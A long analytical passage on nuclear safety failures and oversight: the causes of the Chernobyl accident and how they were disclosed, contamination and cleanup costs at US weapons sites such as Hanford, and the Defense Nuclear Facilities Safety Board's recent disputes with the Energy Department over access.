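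The rod effect is a harder case because, although the warning was secret from the public, the design institute's mailing list includes Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director. The letter even used post-box numbers to disguise the institutes. The designers promised new restrictions but never imposed them. They also left the rods and the operating instructions unchanged, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

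Secrecy probably contributed to the accident, but poor follow-up contributed at least as much. The two may be connected, because a director who knew why the Leningrad tube had burst would have had more reason to act on the letter about the rods.

### Two international reports

The Soviet Union offered the IAEA information within two weeks of the accident, and Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August. They blamed "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the crew (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986). The IAEA's advisers and the Soviet delegation then jointly wrote the agency's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

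The delegates disclosed the steam effect but not the rod effect, though Soviet experts already knew about both. On May 9, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute had written to the country's leaders blaming the reactor's design. Experts from the power ministry reached a similar view later that month. In June, Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute, an institute responsible for the reactor, chaired two meetings that officially blamed the crew. By then engineers had orders to keep every full-length rod at least 1.2 meters inside the core, which corrected the flaw that the delegation left out in Vienna.

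The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and didn't look for another. They had no independent access to the plant's records or staff and relied partly on remarks by Soviet experts. In INSAG-7 they withdrew several of the accusations against the plant's operators.

| Accusation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule |
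| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorize this, and it didn't affect the accident |
| They disabled the protection against low water levels | A backup setting still worked |
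| They let the rod margin fall too low | True, but they probably didn't know the figure or its full importance |

A state can therefore shape an outside inquiry without controlling the investigators, by choosing which documents and witnesses they see. But the Soviet government couldn't predict what others would do with the data it released. In late 1986, Western analysts tried to reproduce the power surge. The steam effect alone seemed too weak, so they proposed that the control rods had added to it. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' role in 1987.

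The first account lasted longer in public. A European Nuclear Society fact file still attributes the accident to the crew's decision to switch off safety systems.

### The case against the operators

Dyatlov and Bryukhanov each received ten-year prison sentences. INSAG-7 still faulted the crew, and judged that their worst mistake was changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. It also argued that with nearly all the rods fully raised, an emergency shutdown would have been dangerously slow even if the rods had been well designed. On this view the operators' decisions were decisive, because the reactor would probably have survived the night if they had abandoned the test at 12:28 a.m.

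That is probably right about the night itself, but Shteynberg's commission described how a crew could have reached the same state without breaking a rule. If a reactor at full power with a margin of 26 rods automatically cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could reduce the margin to below 15 rods in about an hour. Shutting the reactor down might then have caused the same accident. Psychologists who studied Chernobyl's staff found them no better or worse than the staff at other Soviet plants, so some other RBMK crew would probably have had a similar accident eventually.

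### Evacuation and disclosure

The authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the town of about 49,000 next to the plant, on the afternoon of April 27, some 36 hours after the explosion. They told residents to expect to be away for three days. On April 28 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and that evening the Soviet news agency issued a few sentences about an accident. Officials did not decide until early May to evacuate everyone else within 30 kilometers of the plant. They evacuated about 116,000 people in all that year. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke about the accident on television on May 14. The government still disclosed the accident far sooner than the one at Kyshtym, which it took almost 32 years to admit.

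The delay did harm because children took in most of the iodine-131 from fresh milk in the first weeks. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid and has a half-life of eight days. *CIA Chernobyl Files*, a collection of declassified documents, cites a 2011 UN estimate of 7,000 thyroid cancers in children, 15 of them fatal. Poland, relying on its own measurements, began giving children protective iodine on April 29.

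State control also had advantages once the leadership acted. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* describes a government that was unprepared but quickly concentrated its resources on the cleanup, with 22,500 conscripts at work by the end of 1986.

### How many people died

Two workers died within hours, and 28 more plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness over the following months. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary enormously:

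- Up to 4,000 among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people, according to a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments in 2005.
- About 9,000, when the World Health Organization included people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.
- About 16,000 across Europe by 2065, according to epidemiologists at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, who gave a range of 6,700 to 38,000.
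- Nearly a million by 2004, in a book by Russian and Belarusian scientists who attributed regional differences in overall death rates to the fallout. Most specialists reject this, because other causes of death also differed between the regions.

The first three estimates differ mainly in how many people they include. If 500 million Europeans each received half a millisievert, about ten weeks of natural background radiation, the standard risk estimate would predict about 10,000 deaths, too few to detect among the 100 million or so people who would die of cancer anyway. That prediction assumes that even such small doses cause cancer, which is unproven, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to predict a total.

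### Which cause mattered most

Chernobyl was a civilian power plant, so it isn't strictly part of the weapons record. But the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons was responsible for the design of its RBMK reactors, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the same ministry. In 1990 scientists at the Kurchatov Institute acknowledged that years of "accident free operation of military reactors" had led them to rely on written instructions. If those reactors included naval ones, their operation had not been accident-free, because submarines such as K-19 had reactor accidents.

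Other causes came from the civilian power program. The designers accepted the strong steam effect because they wanted more energy from each load of fuel. They designed most emergency responses to reduce power gradually, because a sudden stop would disrupt the electricity grid. Managers' bonuses depended on output. These production goals explain much of the design and some of the crew's persistence. Power companies everywhere want to sell electricity, but Soviet plants had no outside body that could refuse a license. Safety rules required the designers to list and justify every departure from the standards. They listed none, and the regulators approved the design.

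State ownership by itself explains less. The same state built pressurized-water reactors, which lack the RBMK's strong steam effect, and none of them had a comparable accident. After 1986 it gave the RBMKs better control rods and a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds, and they have since run for decades without another explosion. Private owners can ignore warnings too, as Fukushima showed.

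The US Navy's reactors are a closer comparison, since they are also state-owned, secret and largely self-regulated. But Naval Reactors passes reports of one crew's mistakes to the others, whereas Soviet officials hid the cause of the Leningrad accident from the people running identical reactors. Secrecy toward the public makes a program harder to hold to account, but accidents become more likely when the secrecy extends to its own operators.

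## Surveys and audits: contamination at US weapons sites

Contamination at American nuclear weapons plants built up over four decades, mainly through routine work that managers had approved, so there was seldom an accident to investigate. The evidence comes instead from surveys of soil and water, reconstructions of old releases, and audits of the cleanup. Nearly all of this evidence dates from the 1980s or later.

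### Hanford's tanks

Hanford's plutonium plants produced about 525 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste between 1944 and 1988, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*, GAO's March 2026 audit of the largest cleanup projects. About 54 million gallons remain in 177 underground tanks, though older accounts usually say 56 million. Workers evaporated some of the rest, buried some in drums and poured some straight into the soil.

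The waste left Hanford's plants as strong acid. Stainless steel, which resists acid, was scarce during the war, so engineers neutralized the waste with lye and stored it in concrete tanks lined with ordinary carbon steel. The lye added volume and made solids settle out, so the tanks now hold layers of sludge, salt and liquid that are hard to remove and treat. Engineers expected the tanks to last about twenty years. Hanford built 149 with a single steel liner, the last in 1964, and the Department of Energy believes 67 have leaked a total of about a million gallons. The 28 newer tanks have two steel shells, and one has leaked into the space between them. By 2004 workers had pumped most of the loose liquid out of the older tanks, but at least two are still leaking.

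The deliberate discharges were far larger. When tank space ran short in the 1950s, Hanford removed most of the cesium from some tank waste and poured the remaining liquid into the ground. Including lightly contaminated cooling water, the site discharged about 450 billion gallons into the soil, and groundwater under some 60 square miles still fails drinking-water standards. Eight of the nine reactors also drew water from the Columbia River, passed it through the core once and returned it.

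In 1954 Herbert Parker, a senior Hanford manager, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to public fishing. Officials feared the public reaction and feared that data on the river would reveal how much plutonium Hanford made. Hanford published no figures or warnings about the fish until many years later, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994.

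The Atomic Energy Commission knew another way to store such waste. Its Idaho plant, which recovered uranium from used reactor fuel, kept the waste acidic, stored it in stainless steel tanks and, from 1963, baked most of it into a dry powder. Idaho had much less waste to handle, but its main tanks haven't leaked. Hanford, by contrast, was still building single-liner carbon steel tanks almost twenty years after the wartime steel shortage ended.

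### Savannah River, Rocky Flats, Fernald and Oak Ridge

Savannah River also stored its waste in carbon steel tanks, some of which cracked, and more than 30 million gallons remain. Most of the damage to its groundwater came from other parts of the site. After degreasing metal, workers sent the solvents to a settling basin, which leaked. They also poured slightly radioactive water from the separation plants into open basins and expected the soil to filter it. The soil held back much of the radioactivity, but not tritium, which forms part of the water itself and moved with it into streams that feed the Savannah River.

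Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of warheads from 1952 to 1989. Small pieces of plutonium metal can catch fire on their own in air. On September 11, 1957, some ignited in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through attached gloves. The fire reached the filters that kept plutonium out of the exhaust stack and burned through many of them. On May 11, 1969, another fire spread through a line of connected gloveboxes, where some of the radiation shielding was combustible, and nearly breached the roof.

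After the 1969 fire at the Rocky Flats plant, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, collected his own soil samples and found plutonium outside the plant's fence. The Atomic Energy Commission then explained that most of it had come from thousands of drums of plutonium-contaminated oil, rather than from that fire or an earlier one. The drums had stood in a field since the late 1950s and leaked, and the wind had blown the contaminated soil away. This was the plant's largest known release, and it became known only because of Martell's survey.

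In June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. They had a 1986 Department of Energy memo that called some of the plant's waste operations "patently illegal." Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted to indict employees of both Rockwell and the department. The plant never resumed making warhead cores.

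The uranium plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, was called the Feed Materials Production Center, and some neighbors thought it made animal feed. In 1984 residents learned that the plant had released uranium dust and that the Department of Energy had known since 1981 that nearby wells contained uranium. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Y-12 plant used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. It lost track of about two million pounds of mercury, and some of it ran into a creek that flows through the town. The department disclosed this in 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records. A plant to treat mercury in the creek is still under construction, and GAO reports that officials expect it to cost at least $100 million more than the planned $224 million.

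### The Green Run

Airborne iodine-131 exposed more of Hanford's neighbors than the waste tanks did. When workers dissolved irradiated fuel in acid, the iodine escaped through the stacks. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947. By 1949 the plant had cut its daily releases by a factor of 1,000 by fitting scrubbers to the exhaust and letting the fuel cool longer so that more of the iodine decayed.

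On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. In the experiment, called the Green Run because it used fresh, or "green," fuel, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. Because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, this fuel contained roughly 600 to 1,400 times as much of it as fuel cooled for the usual time. The scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine, were off. The plant released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, and GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) put the total release, including other radioactive gases, at almost 28,000 curies.

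The weather was not what the planners had hoped for, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Contamination on some nearby plants was 400 times the limit Hanford had set to protect livestock. The iodine reached Kettle Falls in northern Washington and Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Parker judged the risk to staff negligible, but wrote that his safety division would resist a repeat. Nobody at Hanford yet knew that people received most of their iodine dose from milk. The experiment's intelligence value is doubtful, because ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's secret histories of its atomic detection work.

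The Green Run became notorious after the government made the records public in 1986, but it added only about 1 percent to what Hanford had already emitted. The wartime emissions had a reason and the engineers knew less then, but in 1949 they chose to let the release happen although they knew how to prevent most of it.

### The thyroid study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of thyroid disease, the most likely harm from iodine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hired the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle to do it. The researchers chose people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties, some heavily exposed and some lightly. These people were small children, whose thyroids are the most sensitive, when the releases were greatest. From 5,199 birth records, the researchers found and examined about 3,440 people. The doctors and interviewers didn't know anyone's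 dose.

Few iodine measurements from the 1940s exist, so the thyroid doses came from a model by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory near Hanford. The model estimated how much iodine left the stacks, where the wind took it, how much settled on pasture and how much passed into milk. Interviewers asked parents how much milk each child had drunk and where it came from. For the 3,190 people with estimates, the dose averaged about 180 milligray and ranged from almost nothing to 2,842 milligray.

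The researchers compared disease rates across the range of doses, so they did not need an unexposed group. People with high doses had no more thyroid cancer, nodules or other thyroid disease than people with low doses. When the center and the CDC released a draft in January 1999, the investigators called the findings "clear and unequivocal." Many residents were angry. *Risk Communication, the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study and Draft Reports* (Friedman 2001) describes how officials withheld the findings even from the study's citizen advisers until the day of the release, by which time the *New York Times* had published them. Friedman sat on the committee that later reviewed the draft.

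That committee's report, the National Research Council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, praised the design but found the conclusions too confident. Its main objection was to the dose estimates, which relied on parents recalling how much milk their children drank 40 to 50 years earlier. For 38 percent of participants, no one was available to interview. Errors in these estimates could put some high-dose children in the low-dose group and vice versa, making a true effect look smaller. The researchers had ignored this when they calculated their chance of detecting an effect. Thyroid disease was also more common in the counties with less fallout, for unknown reasons, which could have masked an effect of the iodine.

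The study also found few thyroid cancers, 20 compared with the 34 or so expected on the researchers' assumptions (19 that would have happened anyway and 15 from the radiation). If 34 was the right expectation, the chance of finding 20 or fewer was under 1 percent by the Poisson formula. But the model assumed that about twice as much iodine passed from a cow's feed to its milk as other studies had found. If the true doses were half the estimates, the expected number drops to 26 or 27, and the chance of finding 20 or fewer rises to about one in eight.

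The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* also objected that the researchers hadn't dealt specifically with fallout from bomb tests in Nevada and elsewhere. The researchers answered that their estimates of Nevada fallout didn't change the results. Some scientists thought Hanford had released more iodine than the model assumed, but the Research Council calculated that this would add only about 30 percent.

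The final report, by Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (2002), again found no relationship between dose and disease. The CDC's *HTDS Guide* reasonably says this doesn't prove that Hanford harmed nobody, only that any extra risk is probably too small to observe. The study rules out a large effect on the most exposed children. Under the researchers' own assumptions, the radiation would have given thyroid cancer to only about one in 230 of those they examined. The study did not cover the other contaminants or the plant's workers.

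### Why it went on

Production took priority during the war, and secrecy continued afterward. ACHRE records that General Groves refused DuPont's request to practice an evacuation because it would "cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project." In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, toured nearby farms posing as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture." He told farmers he was testing an instrument that measured their animals' vigor, and held a radiation probe to the animals' throats while two security agents distracted the owners.

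Soon after the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its advisers wrote that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." The commission acted on iodine, which it could reduce by installing filters and waiting longer before processing fuel. Replacing tanks and treating liquid waste would have cost far more, and outsiders couldn't see the damage underground.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission write the rules for its own plants. In 1976 Congress passed a hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, but it did not apply where it conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy took this to mean that its weapons plants were exempt, even for ordinary chemical waste.

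After the news about Oak Ridge's mercury, two environmental groups sued the Department of Energy. In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to Y-12 and that the plant needed permits for what it discharged into streams. The department accepted this for chemical waste, but did not concede until 1987 that the law also covered waste that was both chemically hazardous and radioactive, such as the waste in Hanford's tanks.

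State regulators now had some power over the sites. In May 1989 the Department of Energy signed an agreement with the EPA and Washington State that set enforceable deadlines for cleaning up Hanford over about thirty years. The department has since missed or renegotiated many of them, and expects to finish treating the tank waste in 2079.

Ohio had meanwhile sued over Fernald. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that states couldn't fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws, because Congress hadn't clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress waived that immunity for hazardous waste in October, in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. At its own sites, the Energy Department still regulates radioactive waste that contains no hazardous chemicals.

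Declassification revealed as much as the courts did. Local reporters and a citizens' group worked through the Hanford papers after 1986, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. When a Senate committee published its own study of declassified papers in 1989, its chairman, John Glenn, told reporters that the weapons program had done nothing to warn its workers, The Washington Post reported.

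### The bill

The Department of Energy's environmental liability, or expected cleanup cost, was $538.6 billion in fiscal 2025. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) puts the liability for the whole federal government at $667.3 billion, up from $212 billion in 1997. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the increase after inflation is a little under 60 percent, despite almost three decades of spending on cleanup. Naval Reactors accounts for only $6.5 billion of the department's liability.

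GAO's March audit found that cost estimates for the largest continuing activities had risen by about $75 billion since 2022, and those for the largest construction and demolition projects by about $2 billion. The estimate for Hanford's tank waste accounted for $68 billion of the increase and is now $177 billion. Officials said they already knew about the increases and had reported them to Congress in other estimates. That is only partly reassuring, because it means headquarters' database was years out of date. For six of the 13 activities GAO examined, the site and headquarters gave different current costs. The department's outside auditor, KPMG, also found $66.1 billion of unsupported or inaccurate liability estimates, about an eighth of the total.

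Many smaller jobs have gone better. Of the ten large projects that GAO lists as completed since 2022, six cost less and took less time than planned. Two of the others, at the department's underground waste repository in New Mexico, finished about two years late and together cost $282 million more than the 2022 estimates. The demolition of Hanford's plutonium finishing plant cost $204 million instead of $73 million. Work there had stopped after plutonium dust spread beyond the demolition zone in 2017. The department has finished cleanup at 92 of its 107 sites, including Rocky Flats and Fernald. Rocky Flats cost about $7 billion and closed in 2005. The department had once expected the job to take about 65 years and cost more than $36 billion.

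GAO thinks the department could save more than $100 billion on the rest:

| Change | Possible saving |
|---|---|
| Mix Hanford's remaining low-activity waste with grout, a kind of cement, instead of melting it into glass | Up to $210 billion |
| Use cheaper treatments for Hanford's most radioactive waste | Tens of billions |
| Fill Hanford's emptied tanks with grout and leave them in the ground | Up to $18 billion |
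| Plan shipments of plutonium-contaminated waste better | $700 million over 11 years |

The largest saving, $210 billion, is more than the $177 billion that the Department of Energy now expects to spend on all of Hanford's tank waste, so the two figures must come from different baselines. The higher one dates from a 2020 report by the department, so it would be wrong to subtract the saving directly from today's total.

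GAO also looked at why the department often picks expensive solutions. It reported in early July 2026 that officials had named the solution in the founding documents of 11 of 21 large projects before studying alternatives, against the department's own rules. At Oak Ridge, the stated need was "a new mercury treatment facility." In Idaho, experts told GAO, an agreement with regulators kept the department from pursuing a cheaper and technically sound treatment. The department spent years on another method, then suspended it as unsatisfactory. The agreements that finally forced the department to clean up can thus also commit it to the wrong method. Contractors also help define the goals of the work they then do, and changes made after some recent contracts were awarded added more than $500 million, according to another GAO audit later that July.

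### What the audits miss

Under accounting rules, a cleanup cost counts only if it is probable and can be reasonably estimated. At West Valley, the former private plant in New York, the estimate assumes that the Department of Energy will leave the tanks and buried waste in place. Digging up the waste could add as much as $10.6 billion. *DOE can't pin down costs, schedules for nuclear cleanups* (Dabbs, 2025) reported GAO's finding that the department couldn't readily identify the scope, schedule or cost of cleaning up soil and old landfills. That work may cost about $15 billion at eight sites alone.

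The totals also measure cost rather than danger. The estimate falls when the department leaves contamination in place, even if the risk hasn't changed, and a site with plutonium still deep in its soil can count as finished. Expensive work may remove little risk, as when Hanford turns weakly radioactive liquid into glass. Audits don't count the people made ill by the releases, and they start decades after the decisions that caused the damage. GAO audits can show that the department manages its cleanup badly, but not how much waste a better-run program would have left behind in 1960.

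### Glass at Hanford

Hanford's waste treatment plant is the department's largest construction project. Its 2000 contract put the cost at $4.3 billion, and the plant was supposed to be running by 2011. By 2026 the department had spent more than $17.5 billion on it. The plant began melting low-activity waste into glass in October 2025 (*DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says*, Nuclear News, 2026).

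The more radioactive part, about 3 million gallons, needs another building, which could cost up to $14 billion more to complete. Technical problems slowed work on it from 2012 to 2022. GAO recommended that the department pause construction until it has considered other methods, and repeated the recommendation in July 2026. The department refused because a pause would conflict with its agreed deadlines. The country has no permanent repository for the finished glass.

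About 40 percent of the low-activity waste still has no agreed treatment. In January 2025 the department, the EPA and Washington State agreed on a plan to mix low-activity waste from 22 tanks with grout and dispose of it outside the state.

Savannah River started treating its tank waste earlier than Hanford and chose a cheaper method. It has melted its most radioactive waste into glass since 1996, and it mixes much of the rest with grout and leaves it on site. The Department of Energy puts the cost of Savannah River's tank waste program at $30.3 billion, or about $1,000 a gallon, compared with roughly $3,300 a gallon at Hanford. The comparison isn't exact, because Hanford used several separation processes and its waste is more varied. But the federal government owns both sites, so state ownership doesn't explain the gap.

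### Compensation

For decades the Department of Energy helped its contractors contest claims from sick workers. In 2000 Congress passed a law that pays $150,000 and medical costs to weapons workers with certain illnesses, including cancers that radiation probably caused. Congress later added payments for illnesses caused by toxic chemicals. By 2025 the program had paid more than $25 billion, far more than any court had awarded these workers.

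The public has received less compensation. A 1990 law compensated uranium miners and people who lived downwind of the Nevada bomb tests, and had paid about $2.7 billion when it expired in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000, and extended coverage to more of the West, including New Mexico, and to neighborhoods near Manhattan Project waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. People downwind of Hanford still aren't eligible.

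Some people living downwind of Hanford sued DuPont and General Electric in the early 1990s. In 2005 a jury awarded two plaintiffs with thyroid cancer a total of about $545,000, and the last claims settled in 2015. The government paid the companies' legal costs under a wartime indemnity. Neighbors of Rocky Flats won a $375 million settlement in 2016, which the government also paid.

### The case for the defense

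Wartime urgency excuses only some of this record, because most of the contamination came after the war. In 1944 the government believed it was racing Germany to the bomb, and nobody understood how iodine moved through milk. But Hanford kept building tanks for nearly two decades after the war, Rocky Flats opened in 1952, and most of Y-12's mercury losses occurred in the 1950s.

The standards of the time explain more. Before the 1970s, it was normal in industry to bury chemicals or drain them into streams. General Electric ran Hanford until the mid-1960s, and during those years its own factories in New York State were discharging PCBs, toxic industrial oils, into the Hudson River. By the time they stopped in 1977, they may have discharged as much as 1.3 million pounds. A private company running the weapons program without government secrecy might not have handled waste much better. The standards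 don't excuse everything, though. According to GAO's 1993 review, the Green Run broke Hanford's own limits, and after 1976 the department spent eight years arguing that the new national standards didn't apply to it.

The best argument for state ownership is that the government can still pay for the cleanup. General Electric was rich enough to dredge the Hudson, but many private polluters go bankrupt or abandon their sites. Atlas, which owned a uranium mill at Moab, Utah, went bankrupt in 1998, and the Department of Energy is now moving the radioactive tailings away from the Colorado River at a cost of nearly $1 billion. At West Valley, the public is also paying to clean up after a private operator.

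Being able to pay for cleanup later does little to make anyone careful. An owner who expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but the officials who set Hanford's production goals had left long before the cleanup costs came due. Congress now decides each year how much cleanup to fund, and at the cleanup office's current budget of $8.5 billion a year, the remaining work would take about sixty years.

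## Oversight records: who checks the US weapons complex

Since 1992 states have been able to fine the Department of Energy for mishandling hazardous chemical waste, but no outside body has ever been able to fine it over nuclear safety at the weapons plants. The department writes the nuclear safety rules for these sites, hires the contractors who run them, and decides whether the contractors have complied. The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that it is both "regulator and owner." The main outside check is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which can recommend changes but can't order them.

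### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and licensing nuclear power. The two jobs conflicted in 1956, when a company led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, the breeder reactor where some fuel later melted. The commission's own safety advisers reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the report, and in 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on proposed reactors.

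In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the managers of its own plants, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1972 and 1973 it held long public hearings on whether emergency cooling would work in large power reactors. Some of its own experts testified that they had doubts, and critics accused the commission of playing them down.

The 1974 law that abolished the commission ended this conflict for civilian reactors by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no reactors to promote and no production targets to meet. But with few exceptions, the law gave the NRC no authority over the weapons plants, so the agencies that took over those plants were also responsible for regulating them.

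### Why Congress chose an adviser

The Chernobyl accident drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which also used graphite to slow neutrons and had no containment building. The Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its production reactors. In 1987 the reviewers reported that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and they recommended outside oversight.

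Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. It has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and a staff of about 130. It covers weapons and cleanup facilities at 11 sites, but not Naval Reactors or the safety of the warheads.

An oversight body that could only advise left production decisions with the Secretary of Energy, which appealed to people who worried about maintaining the arsenal. In the mid-1990s an outside committee recommended ending self-regulation at the Energy Department's sites. The department tried Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversight at a few facilities but dropped the idea in 1999, arguing that the benefits would not justify the cost.

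### How a recommendation works

The process begins with the board's engineers, some of whom work full time at the largest sites. If they find a serious problem, the law sets out what follows:

1. The board drafts a recommendation, which must assess the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board votes, sends the final version to the secretary and publishes it. Voting requires a quorum of three members.
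3. The secretary has 45 days, or longer if the board agrees, to accept or reject all or part of it in writing.
4. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation, and the secretary then makes a final decision.
5. If the secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write an implementation plan, with one possible extension, and a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

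For an imminent or severe threat, the board goes to the president as well.

The board's influence therefore depends on publicity and on a secretary's reluctance to refuse in writing. That was enough in 1994. The weapons plants had stopped work abruptly a few years earlier, leaving plutonium in tanks of solution, in residues and in containers never meant for long storage. At Hanford, used reactor fuel was corroding in pools near the Columbia River. That May the board recommended a single plan for all the sites, to stabilize the most dangerous material within two or three years and the rest within about eight.

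The department accepted the board's recommendation and adopted a standard for storing plutonium. Workers had to heat the material until almost no moisture remained, then weld it inside two nested steel cans. The work fell behind, and the board issued a second recommendation in 2000 pressing for it. By the mid-2000s workers had packaged the plutonium at Hanford and Rocky Flats and removed the corroding fuel from Hanford's pools. Department staff knew about many of these hazards, so some of the work would have happened without the board. The board made it a single program with public deadlines, and the department had to explain any it missed.

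Other recommendations have had less effect. In 2019 the board said that an earthquake and fire at Savannah River's tritium plants could give nearby workers large radiation doses. The department rejected the recommendation, and the board could only ask for annual progress reports, the latest of which is overdue. The department accepted a 2020 recommendation to tighten its nuclear safety rules, and finished 11 of the 17 steps in its plan before October 2024. In May 2025 it told the board that it could no longer say when it would finish three overdue steps, including the main new safety order.

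### The first access dispute

The law gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary for its advisory work. In 2018 the department issued an order that reserved for itself some of the judgments about what access was necessary. The board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, said officials had worked toward such a policy for more than a decade, under three presidents, and had issued it without formal comments from the board. Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico said the department "cannot be blindly trusted to regulate itself," in an email quoted by Insurance Journal (2018).

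This oversight continued only because Congress responded with a law that narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access. The department rewrote its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how they would share information.

### From no denials to eight

In July 2025, the board's acting chairman reported no denials of access in the previous six months (Summers 2025). The department says that in the year to September 2025 it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests.

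In January 2026 Lee, by then the only member left, again reported no formal denials but listed five concerns about delay (Lee, 2026). The most serious involved an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Leaders of NNSA, the weapons agency, were considering a fire protection exemption that their own experts had found technically unjustified. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the exemption, and during that time the agency's leaders conditionally approved it.

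In July, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history." NNSA had dropped the board's staff from its regular safety call with the sites and from meetings on upcoming experiments in Nevada, and had stopped sending them a weekly report from the Y-12 plant. It had also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads.

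The eight denials vary in seriousness. NNSA still sent the slides from its safety call, and it restored some of the Nevada reports with parts blacked out. The Pantex refusal matters more, because without the reviews the board can't judge whether the exemptions are sound.

A ninth case may matter most, though the board doesn't count it as an explicit denial. In March NNSA paused cooperation with a board review of the electrical testers that workers use on warheads at Pantex. These testers help prevent stray current from reaching a nuclear explosive, the danger that worried Sandia's engineers after Goldsboro. NNSA said it was checking whether the review fell within the board's jurisdiction and had not reported an answer by July.

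### The department's case

The department explained its reasoning in a memo of March 10, 2026, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest. James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the cleanup office wrote the memo for the managers of the field sites. They said that the department must cooperate with the board, but that staff at some sites had complained of inspectors asking for things outside their authority. They described the board as an advisory body whose recommendations the secretary can reject. They told the sites not to give the board draft rules or internal deliberations, and to send any doubtful request to headquarters before answering.

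The memo is right that the board can't direct operations and has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or weapon design. But the law lets the board decide what information it needs, and the secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their work. The law excludes weapon safety from the board's functions but still entitles it to any weapons information it needs for the rest of its work. The ban on sharing drafts is the weakest part of the memo. The department took the same position in 2018, and Congress responded by requiring the board by law to protect deliberative information it receives, which makes sense only if the board is entitled to receive it. GAO read the law the same way.

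Some department officials also argued that they didn't have to answer a board without a quorum. The board replied that the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members it has. Wright had not answered the protest by July 10. Access to the Nevada site was still limited in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

### One member and no weekly reports

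The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lacked a quorum since January 2025, according to a Seattle Times article excerpted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). Without one, it can't vote on formal recommendations, its strongest tool. The Department of Energy isn't solely responsible, because the president nominates the board's members and the Senate confirms them.

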